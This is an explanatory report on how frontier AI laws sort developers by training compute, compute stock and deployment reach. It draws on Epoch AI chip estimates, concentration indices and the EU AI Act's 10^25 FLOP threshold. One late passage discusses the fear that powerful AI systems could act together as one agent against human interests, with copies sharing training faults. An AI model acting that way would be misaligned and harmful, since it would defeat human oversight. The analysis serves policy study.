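# Sorting frontier AI developers for regulation by computing power and deployment reach

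## What regulators sort developers by, and why

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. These models answer questions, write software and run inside other firms' products. Lawmakers worry about rare disasters, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and about slower damage through everyday use. The European Union and several American states now have frontier AI laws, and each law has to specify which developers it covers. Developers range from university groups to companies with computing budgets in the tens of billions of dollars. A reporting duty that a small team at a large company can handle could put a start-up out of business.

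Lawmakers write a coverage trigger into the statute, a measurable condition that brings a developer or a model under the law. The two most common triggers are how much computing power a developer has and how widely people use its systems, though statutes often use a proxy such as revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, describes the mechanism as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Older laws contain many such rules. American employers with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

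Nobody can yet measure risk well enough to make it the trigger for a legal duty, though it would be a more natural one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that experts still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous, and that such properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. They also warn that if finding a dangerous property brought a developer under the law, developers would have an incentive not to look. Part of the purpose of regulating now is also to gather evidence about risk, which is harder if the law applies only once that evidence exists.

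Most laws use a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy, and that the computing power used in training is a worse one but fairly easy to measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy that fails. People can also game proxies. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on how to define frontier AI, recall that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and that many people responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones.

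The same workshops found that the word "frontier" is ambiguous. It can mean the most advanced models at a given time, which change as the field advances, or all models above a fixed level of danger, whose number only grows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the first meaning and counts any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best as frontier. That is sensible as a description, but a developer would need to know how its rivals score to tell whether it was covered. A numerical threshold fixed in a statute avoids this problem, but it starts to go out of date immediately.

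### Four quantities

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chatbot's developer has used nearly all of the model's training compute before the first customer types a question. Bommasani's *Drawing Lines* (2023), an analysis from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 600,000 years to match that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

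**Inference compute** is the computing power used to run a model after training. Asking a chatbot for a week's dinner menus uses a little, and telling it to think for ten minutes first uses much more. By May 2026 Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens (fragments of words) a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Such totals seem to mostly reflect computing effort rather than popularity, as The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued of an earlier figure, because one engineer with a hard problem can use as many tokens as a crowd of people asking for recipes.

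**Compute stock** is all the AI computing power a company owns or rents at a given time, whether or not it is in use. Because companies use different chips, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing as much power as about 1.5 million American homes. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training and half to serving customers. A legal limit on stock would therefore differ from a limit on training compute, a distinction that Heim and Koessler (2024) draw explicitly in *Training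 Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines **reach** as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone typing into a chatbot but not someone reading an article the chatbot wrote, since otherwise nearly everyone online would count. A wider definition is more useful for comparing developers. It also includes the businesses and other systems that use a model, and the people who encounter it through another company's product. Those people are easy to miss, because a firm that connects its app to a model through a programming interface (an API) may appear in the developer's records as one user while serving millions. OpenAI is at the top of the scale, with around one billion users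 of its products by Epoch AI's estimate.

### Model, company, cost, impact

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish model-based triggers, which depend on a property of a model, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, from entity-based triggers, which depend on a property of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. A statute could also combine the two, either by regulating a company's whole conduct once it had trained a single model above the compute threshold or by applying only to companies that meet both kinds of test. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is model-based, while California has since combined training compute with revenue.

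Bommasani, Singer and colleagues divide the ground more finely, into four families of threshold, and pair each with a rule from another field.

| Family | Example for AI | Comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level properties | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer employees escape some injury record-keeping |
| Cost-level properties | Computing cost of developing a model | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit |
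| Model-level properties | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact-level properties | Number of commercial users | Platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter duties |

The two vocabularies do not fully match, because the California scheme classifies training compute as a cost, while Ball and Ramakrishnan classify it as a property of the model.

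Bommasani and colleagues ask when each quantity becomes known, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute can be estimated early, and developers already do this for their budgets before training starts. Impact can't be measured until release, because a model has no users before then. A law that relied only on user numbers could hardly govern how a developer chooses its training data, because training would be over by the time the law applied.

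Even so, they advise against using training compute alone, for five reasons:

- Models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of it, so one number cannot suit them all.
- Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, which means constant updating.
- Compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how a developer distributes a model and who takes it up.
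- Developers now get more of their gains from inference compute, which a training threshold does not count.
- The accounting has become difficult where one model learns from another's outputs, or from large amounts of machine-made data.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which uses extra computing power at inference to work through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations that a vetoed California bill had proposed as a threshold.

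Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened. They still think compute is the best measure available before release, because it tracks capability to a degree, outsiders can potentially verify it, and it steers regulation towards the developers with the most money. Heim and Koessler likewise call it the most suitable metric at present for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues would keep it only for that purpose, as an easily applied first filter, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The remaining problem is largely how to keep the threshold up to date. Erben and colleagues want it to catch the ten to twenty most advanced models. According to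 Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and on current trends there will be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, so a threshold fixed at that level would soon catch many models that are no longer at the frontier.

The California group is also wary of developer-level thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have had few employees for their influence, while an industrial giant that is merely trying out AI has plenty. *Drawing Lines* had already rejected such measures in 2023 on much the same grounds. This looks like a direct hit on entity-based regulation, but I<br>

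 would read it more narrowly. The objection is to head count and similar general measures of size, and a company's spending on AI research is a different thing to count.

*Drawing Lines* favoured demonstrated impact as the criterion, arguing that the reason to scrutinise a model is what it does in the world. It considered capability tests promising but immature. It also acknowledged that no one was tracking which products ran on which models, and that a simple count of users would treat someone using the language app Duolingo the same as someone using a model at the bank Morgan Stanley. As a modest remedy, it proposed that anyone registering a high-risk AI system in the EU's public database should have to declare the models it runs on.

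### Three aims

Bommasani and colleagues' default rule is that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. Three purposes are relevant here, and they call for different measures.

The first goal is preventing catastrophe, such as mass-casualty weapons or a large autonomous cyberattack. Capability matters most for this goal, so training compute is the relevant proxy, and inference compute is increasingly relevant too. The number of users matters much less, because a single malicious user, or a model that the developer runs only for itself, could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

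Sorting developers by deployment reach serves a separate purpose, which is to limit harm that spreads through wide use. Röttger and colleagues mainly have bias in mind. A chatbot that leans to one side of a political question barely affects one conversation, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable. They expect such harms to be less severe than catastrophic misuse, but think they are almost certainly happening already. Their view that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe is more doubtful. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an attack on a system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations rely on, causing failures across the economy even though the model itself has no dangerous skill. Röttger and colleagues exclude use in critical infrastructure from their study, so the two positions do not fully address the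 same cases. A user count alone would miss this danger, since a hospital network and a recipe app can have the same number of accounts.

Some lawmakers also want to limit concentrated power, and *Drawing Lines* lists market concentration among the motives for regulating these models. The most direct measure is a developer's compute stock, more as a share of the world's total than as an absolute amount. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Reach also matters when customers come to depend on one supplier. The training compute of a single model is a poor guide to either compute share or customer dependence. The aim of limiting concentration also affects how high to set any threshold, because heavy duties on small firms can entrench the large ones.

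### Compute and use together

Crossing computing power with breadth of use gives four groups. The grid is only an aid to reading, and no statute uses it.

| | Wide use | Little use |
|---|---|---|
| **Much compute** | Large developers with mass-market products | Developers that keep a powerful model in-house |
| **Little compute** | Makers of cheap models that spread widely | University groups and makers of specialist tools |

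OpenAI and Google belong in the top left (high compute, wide deployment), and almost any sensible regulatory trigger will cover them. Fewer developers belong in the top right (high compute, narrow deployment), but they matter for catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model only to trade on financial markets. A user count would miss this developer, but a compute threshold or a spending test could cover it.

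Stable Diffusion, an image generator, belongs in the bottom left. It took little compute by the standards of language models, yet *Drawing Lines* cites direct evidence that it contributed to AI-generated pornography. A compute threshold low enough to include it would also cover many language models. Small firms that host other developers' models can also fall in the bottom left, which is why Röttger and colleagues would decide who must report by number of users rather than by staff or revenue.

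Most developers are in the bottom right, and most of them give regulators little cause for concern. Developers of specialist biology models are the most likely exception. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set its general threshold at 10^26 FLOP but used 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological data.

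## Who owns and who uses the world's AI computing power

No government publishes a register of AI chips, so sorting developers by compute stock requires estimates. Epoch AI publishes two detailed sets, one for the companies that own the chips and one for the developers that use them, and the rankings differ considerably.

### Chip owners

Most of the world's AI compute runs on Nvidia chips, so estimating who owns it mostly means dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses average prices to convert Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips, then allots the chips to buyers. Nvidia tells investors that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one pays. For that, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2024 average 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. It then checks these shares against each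 company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because a constant 11% would have meant that Nvidia's portion of Meta's spending shrank during a building boom. Finally, it makes a small correction for bulk discounts, since a buyer who pays 5 to 10% less per chip ends up with 3 to 6% more chips than its share of revenue implies.

The evidence is more direct for some owners. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. Epoch AI counts all TPUs through 2025 as Google's and all Trainium chips through 2025 as Amazon's. CoreWeave, a cloud company that works almost entirely on AI, told investors it had 250,000 graphics chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. xAI, which has since merged into SpaceX, keeps nearly all its chips in two data centres near Memphis, and Epoch AI tracks both.

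AI computing power totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google owned the most, about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. The table uses 3.4 million for Microsoft and 1.1 million for Oracle. A later calculation uses its last column.

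| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17.0% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.1 | 5.5% | 30 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25% | 18 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.55 | 2.75% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.3 | 21.5% | see below |

The top five add up to 71.5%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 71%. "Everyone else" includes all Chinese companies, which together own just over 5% of the world's total. It also includes dozens of smaller AI clouds, national laboratories, and projects sponsored by governments outside the United States but mostly owned by companies.

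These figures are medians from simulations, and the ranges are wide. Google's TPUs, for example, could amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. An error in that total moves every buyer's figure in the same direction, so overlapping ranges do not always put a ranking in doubt.

Corrections have also changed the totals. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group discovered in April 2026 that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "other", and it cut the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The double count probably explains why Network World, five days before the correction, put the five companies' share at only "more than 60%". Two weeks after the correction, Epoch AI added an estimate that smugglers took between 300,000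 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought legally since 2022 is 400,000.

### Chip users

OpenAI and Anthropic, which lawmakers would want any frontier AI law to cover, are missing from that table because they rent nearly all their compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta, by contrast, own far more compute than their AI laboratories use. About half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, according to its finance chief. Meta uses much of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

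Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The right-hand columns are based on an assumed world total of 16 million, for reasons given below.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% | 119 |
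| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% | 15 |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. OpenAI published its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and got a similar result, 1.64 million. Anthropic has disclosed nothing comparable, so its figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

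To estimate Google DeepMind's computing power, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owns and subtracts those awaiting installation, which leaves 3.4 million. It then assumes that DeepMind gets about 35% of the half used for cloud and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Epoch AI similarly assumes that Meta's laboratory gets roughly half of Meta's installed chips, an assumption it calls "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's number is the firmest, although the documentation lists 635,000 and the published table lists 615,000.

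Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how long chips wait between sale and use. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that with a delay of one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million sold were running at the end of 2025, which gives the five developers 38%. With a delay of two quarters, the operating total falls to about 12 million and their share is close to half. The rest probably went to less prominent developers, to firms running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics. Epoch AI has covered only American developers so far, though it believes these five had the most compute of any.

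### One index, several answers

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 25% of the market adds 625 points, while five firms with 5% each add 125 in total.

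For owners, the seven named companies contribute 1,258 points. The unlisted 21.5% needs some care. Treating it as a single owner would add 462 points, which is plainly wrong, because dozens of companies share it. If its owners were all tiny, it would add almost nothing. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner in the world, so no unlisted owner should hold more than CoreWeave's 4.25%, and about five owners of that size would fill the gap and add some 90 points. **The index by owner therefore lies between about 1,260 and 1,350.**

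The five developers contribute about 325 points to the index by user, and unlisted users account for the remaining 62% of computing power. If none of these users is larger than SpaceXAI, they add at most 237 points, the amount that sixteen users of its size would add. The index by user would then be between about 325 and 560, less than half the figure for owners.

Renting explains most of the difference. When chips are counted by owner, Google's quarter of the world's total counts as a single holding and adds 625 points. When they are counted by user, DeepMind's share adds 98 points, and the rest of Google's chips are divided between cloud customers, including Anthropic, and Google's other products. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are not listed separately as users because Epoch AI has no figures for their own use. Renting also concentrates some chips, since OpenAI counts as owning none but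 is the largest user, but in these figures it spreads chips among users much more than it concentrates them.

One of two choices that greatly affect the user calculation is whether to count a laboratory or its parent company. Meta's recommendation systems alone used around 0.8 million H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI used, which contradicts the assumption about unlisted users. Laws often add together companies under common control, a practice called affiliate aggregation. If Google and Meta are counted as whole companies, excluding the computing power Google rents out, their shares rise to about 14% and 11%, and the named users contribute about 525 points instead of 325.

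The index also depends on how the market is defined. If only the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents count, OpenAI's share is 28%, SpaceXAI's is 10%, and the index rises to about 2,220. That is above the American threshold for high concentration, though it overstates concentration by leaving out every Chinese laboratory. A regulator worried about frontier development would still learn more from it than from an index that includes computing power used for services like Instagram's feed.

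Concentration among users may also rise quickly. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them, increase their compute a third faster than the world total grows, and have about 80% within five years. If they split that share evenly, the index would be above 3,200. Epoch AI does not expect the trend to run that smoothly, since two companies with most of the world's chips could hardly keep growing faster than the total supply.

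### What a regulator could count

The number of chips a company owns is the most tangible quantity, since chip makers have sales records and buyers list the hardware among their assets. But Nvidia often delivers chips to server assemblers and has to estimate who the final customer is. Most of the smuggling to China seems to go through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. Ownership can also be shared. For example, xAI and outside investors jointly own Colossus 2, the larger of the Memphis data centres.

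The number of chips a developer rents is a closer measure of what it can do than the number it owns. The cloud company and its tenant both hold the rental contract, so a regulator could check one company's report against the other's. But the number can change quickly. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A report filed the previous December would have listed those chips under xAI.

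Data-centre operators and electricity suppliers know each site's power capacity, and outsiders can partly verify it from satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Computing power per megawatt depends on the chip. Amazon's Trainium2 chips deliver about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against roughly 980 for the other chips that Anthropic rents. Companies also differ on whether they report the power capacity of the computers alone or of the whole building, which can be 10 to 70% higher.

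Compute spending is recorded in a developer's own accounts, which auditors already check, but it is an imperfect measure of compute because developers pay different prices. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet Epoch AI's median estimates suggest that Anthropic ended the year with 68% as much compute. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips may each explain part of the gap. Google, which pays no cloud company's profit margin, probably gets an hour of computing on its TPUs for less than half of what a laboratory pays to rent Nvidia chips. A threshold in dollars would therefore be easier on Google than on a rival that rents the same amount of compute.

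Revenue-sharing deals between laboratories and cloud companies distort the spending and chip counts. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Until 2026 OpenAI booked 20% of that revenue and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models in much the same way, but Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the compute and records the cloud companies' share as an expense. Epoch AI therefore counts those chips as Anthropic's.

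The effect is large enough to matter near a threshold. According to the published figures, OpenAI had 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. The chips at issue make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total and perhaps as much as a quarter of OpenAI's. Excluding them for both companies raises the ratio to about 1.6, and including them for both could raise it to 1.8. A statute that relied on each company's own accounting would compare totals calculated in different ways. Deals also change. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales, though the chips still run its models.

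One American rule did look at facilities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the federal government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster qualified if it met three conditions:

- its machines stood together in a single data centre;
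- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them;
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Such a cluster would take about twelve days at its full theoretical rate to reach 10^26 operations, the order's separate threshold for a single model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order did not say at what numerical precision to count operations, and that could decide whether a site was covered. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 of them would reach the threshold. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, the more usual choice for training at the time, so about 101,000 would be needed. When xAI switched on Colossus 1 in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, the site was at about twice the threshold counted at 8-bit precision and 1% short of it at 16-bit. The largest sites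 would soon have passed the threshold at either precision, since the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A more lasting limitation is that the reporting duty fell most naturally on whoever held the hardware. Amazon would have reported the Indiana campus it built for Anthropic, while a developer that rented many smaller clusters might not have appeared in any report.

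### Concentrated compute as a danger in itself

The argument from concentrated power applies even if no particular model is dangerous. Research, training and serving customers all need chips, and a chip in use by one company is unavailable to everyone else. Rivals can't copy a data centre the way they can copy an algorithm. Whoever controls a large stock of chips can also switch it between purposes. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and the same chips could instead run many copies of a finished model. As AI does more of the world's work, including AI research, a lead in compute could become a lead in labour, and then economic or political power that competitors, customers and employees could no longer check.

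A milder, commercial version is already easy to observe. The technology analyst Carmi Levy told Network World that when the large cloud providers are nearly the only suppliers, they can influence prices, terms and availability. But the index by owner is below the usual threshold for high concentration, and the owners supply their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. That could indicate a working market or dependence, and which one it is would become clear only if Google someday had a reason to stop.

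*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an online essay, describes three kinds of concentration that people often confuse. Development is concentrated when a few organisations build the most advanced models. Provision of services is concentrated when a few companies host the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated when a few people or institutions decide what the systems do. One kind can exist without another. For example, a few developers could license their models to thousands of hosts, or a few hosts could let millions of customers set their own tasks. According to the essay, development is concentrated, services are becoming so, and control is fairly diffuse.

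The index by user is mainly relevant to development, and the index by owner is mainly relevant to who could provide services. A company that owns many chips could still have little to offer, because customers mostly want particular models. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis says that frontier models bring in the vast majority of revenue from API access to models, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a great advantage because they are allowed to sell them.

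The essay makes the distinction partly because of the fear that all powerful AI systems might act together as one agent against human interests. It argues that this requires concentrated control, and that a few dominant developers or hosts would not be enough. That seems right only to the extent that users' instructions determine what the systems do. Millions of customers may be directing copies of one model, but those copies share any faults from its training.

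A commenter on the essay objected that the three kinds form a chain, because anyone who controls the models and the hardware can cut everyone else off. The author replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' money and so leaves them in practical control, and that contracts and law can strengthen the customers' position. This argument works for a company that gains most by renting out its chips, but it is weaker for a developer that might gain more by keeping them for its own research. OpenAI already used about half of its compute for its own research in 2025. If it used the other half for research too, its customers would lose access, but neither index would change.

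## The European Union's systemic-risk line

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for AI models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the companies that put these models on the EU market. Providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models. The threshold for this category is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It does not depend on the company's size, unlike the thresholds in the American state laws that combine 10^26 FLOP with revenue.

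Only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Narrow models are excluded however much compute they take. The Commission's examples include models for playing chess, modelling weather and transcribing speech, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. Specialist biology models, for which President Biden's order set a lower threshold, would probably be excluded for the same reason.

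The model also has to be on the EU market. Offering it through an API, a download or a chatbot qualifies, and so does internal use that is essential to a service for outsiders. A developer that kept a powerful model only for its own research could stay outside the Act at any level of compute.

### From presumption to designation

The current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the bar rises as the most advanced models improve. Because a provider can't easily tell how an unfinished model will compare with its rivals' models, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities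 in any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Notification can be due long before the model exists. Developers allocate their chips in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider reports the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring, because later training could still push the model over it.

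The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the European Commission wants evidence such as benchmark scores, including forecast scores if training is not finished. The Commission will not accept safeguards as an argument because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must manage. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

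Rebuttal becomes more important as the threshold ages. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP used a twenty-fifth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, and its provider could plausibly show that it doesn't match the most advanced models of 2026. In principle, then, the threshold only determines which providers have to make that argument, but someone has to read each one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36.

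A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matched the best models would be harder to deal with. It would belong in the systemic-risk class by definition, but the Commission has not yet specified any test of high-impact capabilities other than the compute threshold. Its guidelines require notification only when a model meets that threshold or falls under a rule on large modifications. The provider would therefore have no duty to report the model, and the Commission would have to discover it itself.

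The Commission can then designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. If the provider had crossed the compute threshold without notifying the Commission, the duties apply from when it crossed, and it may be fined. A provider designated on the basis of Annex XIII can request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

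### Reach in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its tested capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

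The other two criteria are about reach. Point (f) is whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the Commission must presume once the provider has made the model available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". Point (g) is "the number of registered end-users", with no threshold.

Ten thousand businesses is a low threshold for a general-purpose model. It is based on availability, so a model offered through a large cloud company's catalogue might meet it on the first day, before many customers had tried it. But the presumption applies only to point (f) of Annex XIII. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, designation depends on an overall assessment, so having 10,000 business users does not by itself bring a model under the heavier duties. Annex XIII is much weaker in this respect than the Digital Services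 Act, under which user numbers alone can lead to designation.

A registered business user, such as an API account, may also represent anywhere from two people to millions. The problem is greater for open-weight models because people can download and run them without registering with the developer, so a widely copied one could have almost no reach under points (f) and (g).

The Act leaves unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 allows designation for "an impact equivalent" to that of a high-capability model, which suggests that it could. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the provider of a popular but mediocre chatbot would surely cite that definition to contest designation. The same uncertainty applies to the political bias that worried Röttger and colleagues,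 because that risk comes from a model's reach rather than from high-impact capabilities.

### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, the Commission's guidelines offer a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to run through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under the general-purpose threshold.

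Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, which avoids the ambiguity in the American rule on computing clusters. With either method, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.1 × 10^25. Any model with a reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have crossed the threshold.

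The harder problem is what to include. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the European Commission applies it as follows:

- Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data counts if the data is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count.
- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible does not count.
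- If a developer builds on existing model weights or merges several models, the compute that trained those weights counts.
- Safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something do not count.
- In distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", the compute that trained the teacher does not count.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 400 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens, which the developer keeps private.

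| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

The counted total is 1.06 × 10^25, just over the line. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 9.0 × 10^24, and the student would be under the line with the same abilities. If the developer had instead thrown away three tokens for every one it kept, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25. The teacher is the largest item, but it does not affect any of these totals.

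The teacher would be well above the threshold, so a developer that sold it in Europe would have one covered model anyway. If the developer kept the teacher in-house and used it to make training data for a commercial product, that might qualify as internal use essential to a service, but the Commission's examples do not settle this.

### Ways to stay under

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that reduce training compute without losing capability. The Commission's guidelines, published later, address some of these techniques better than others.

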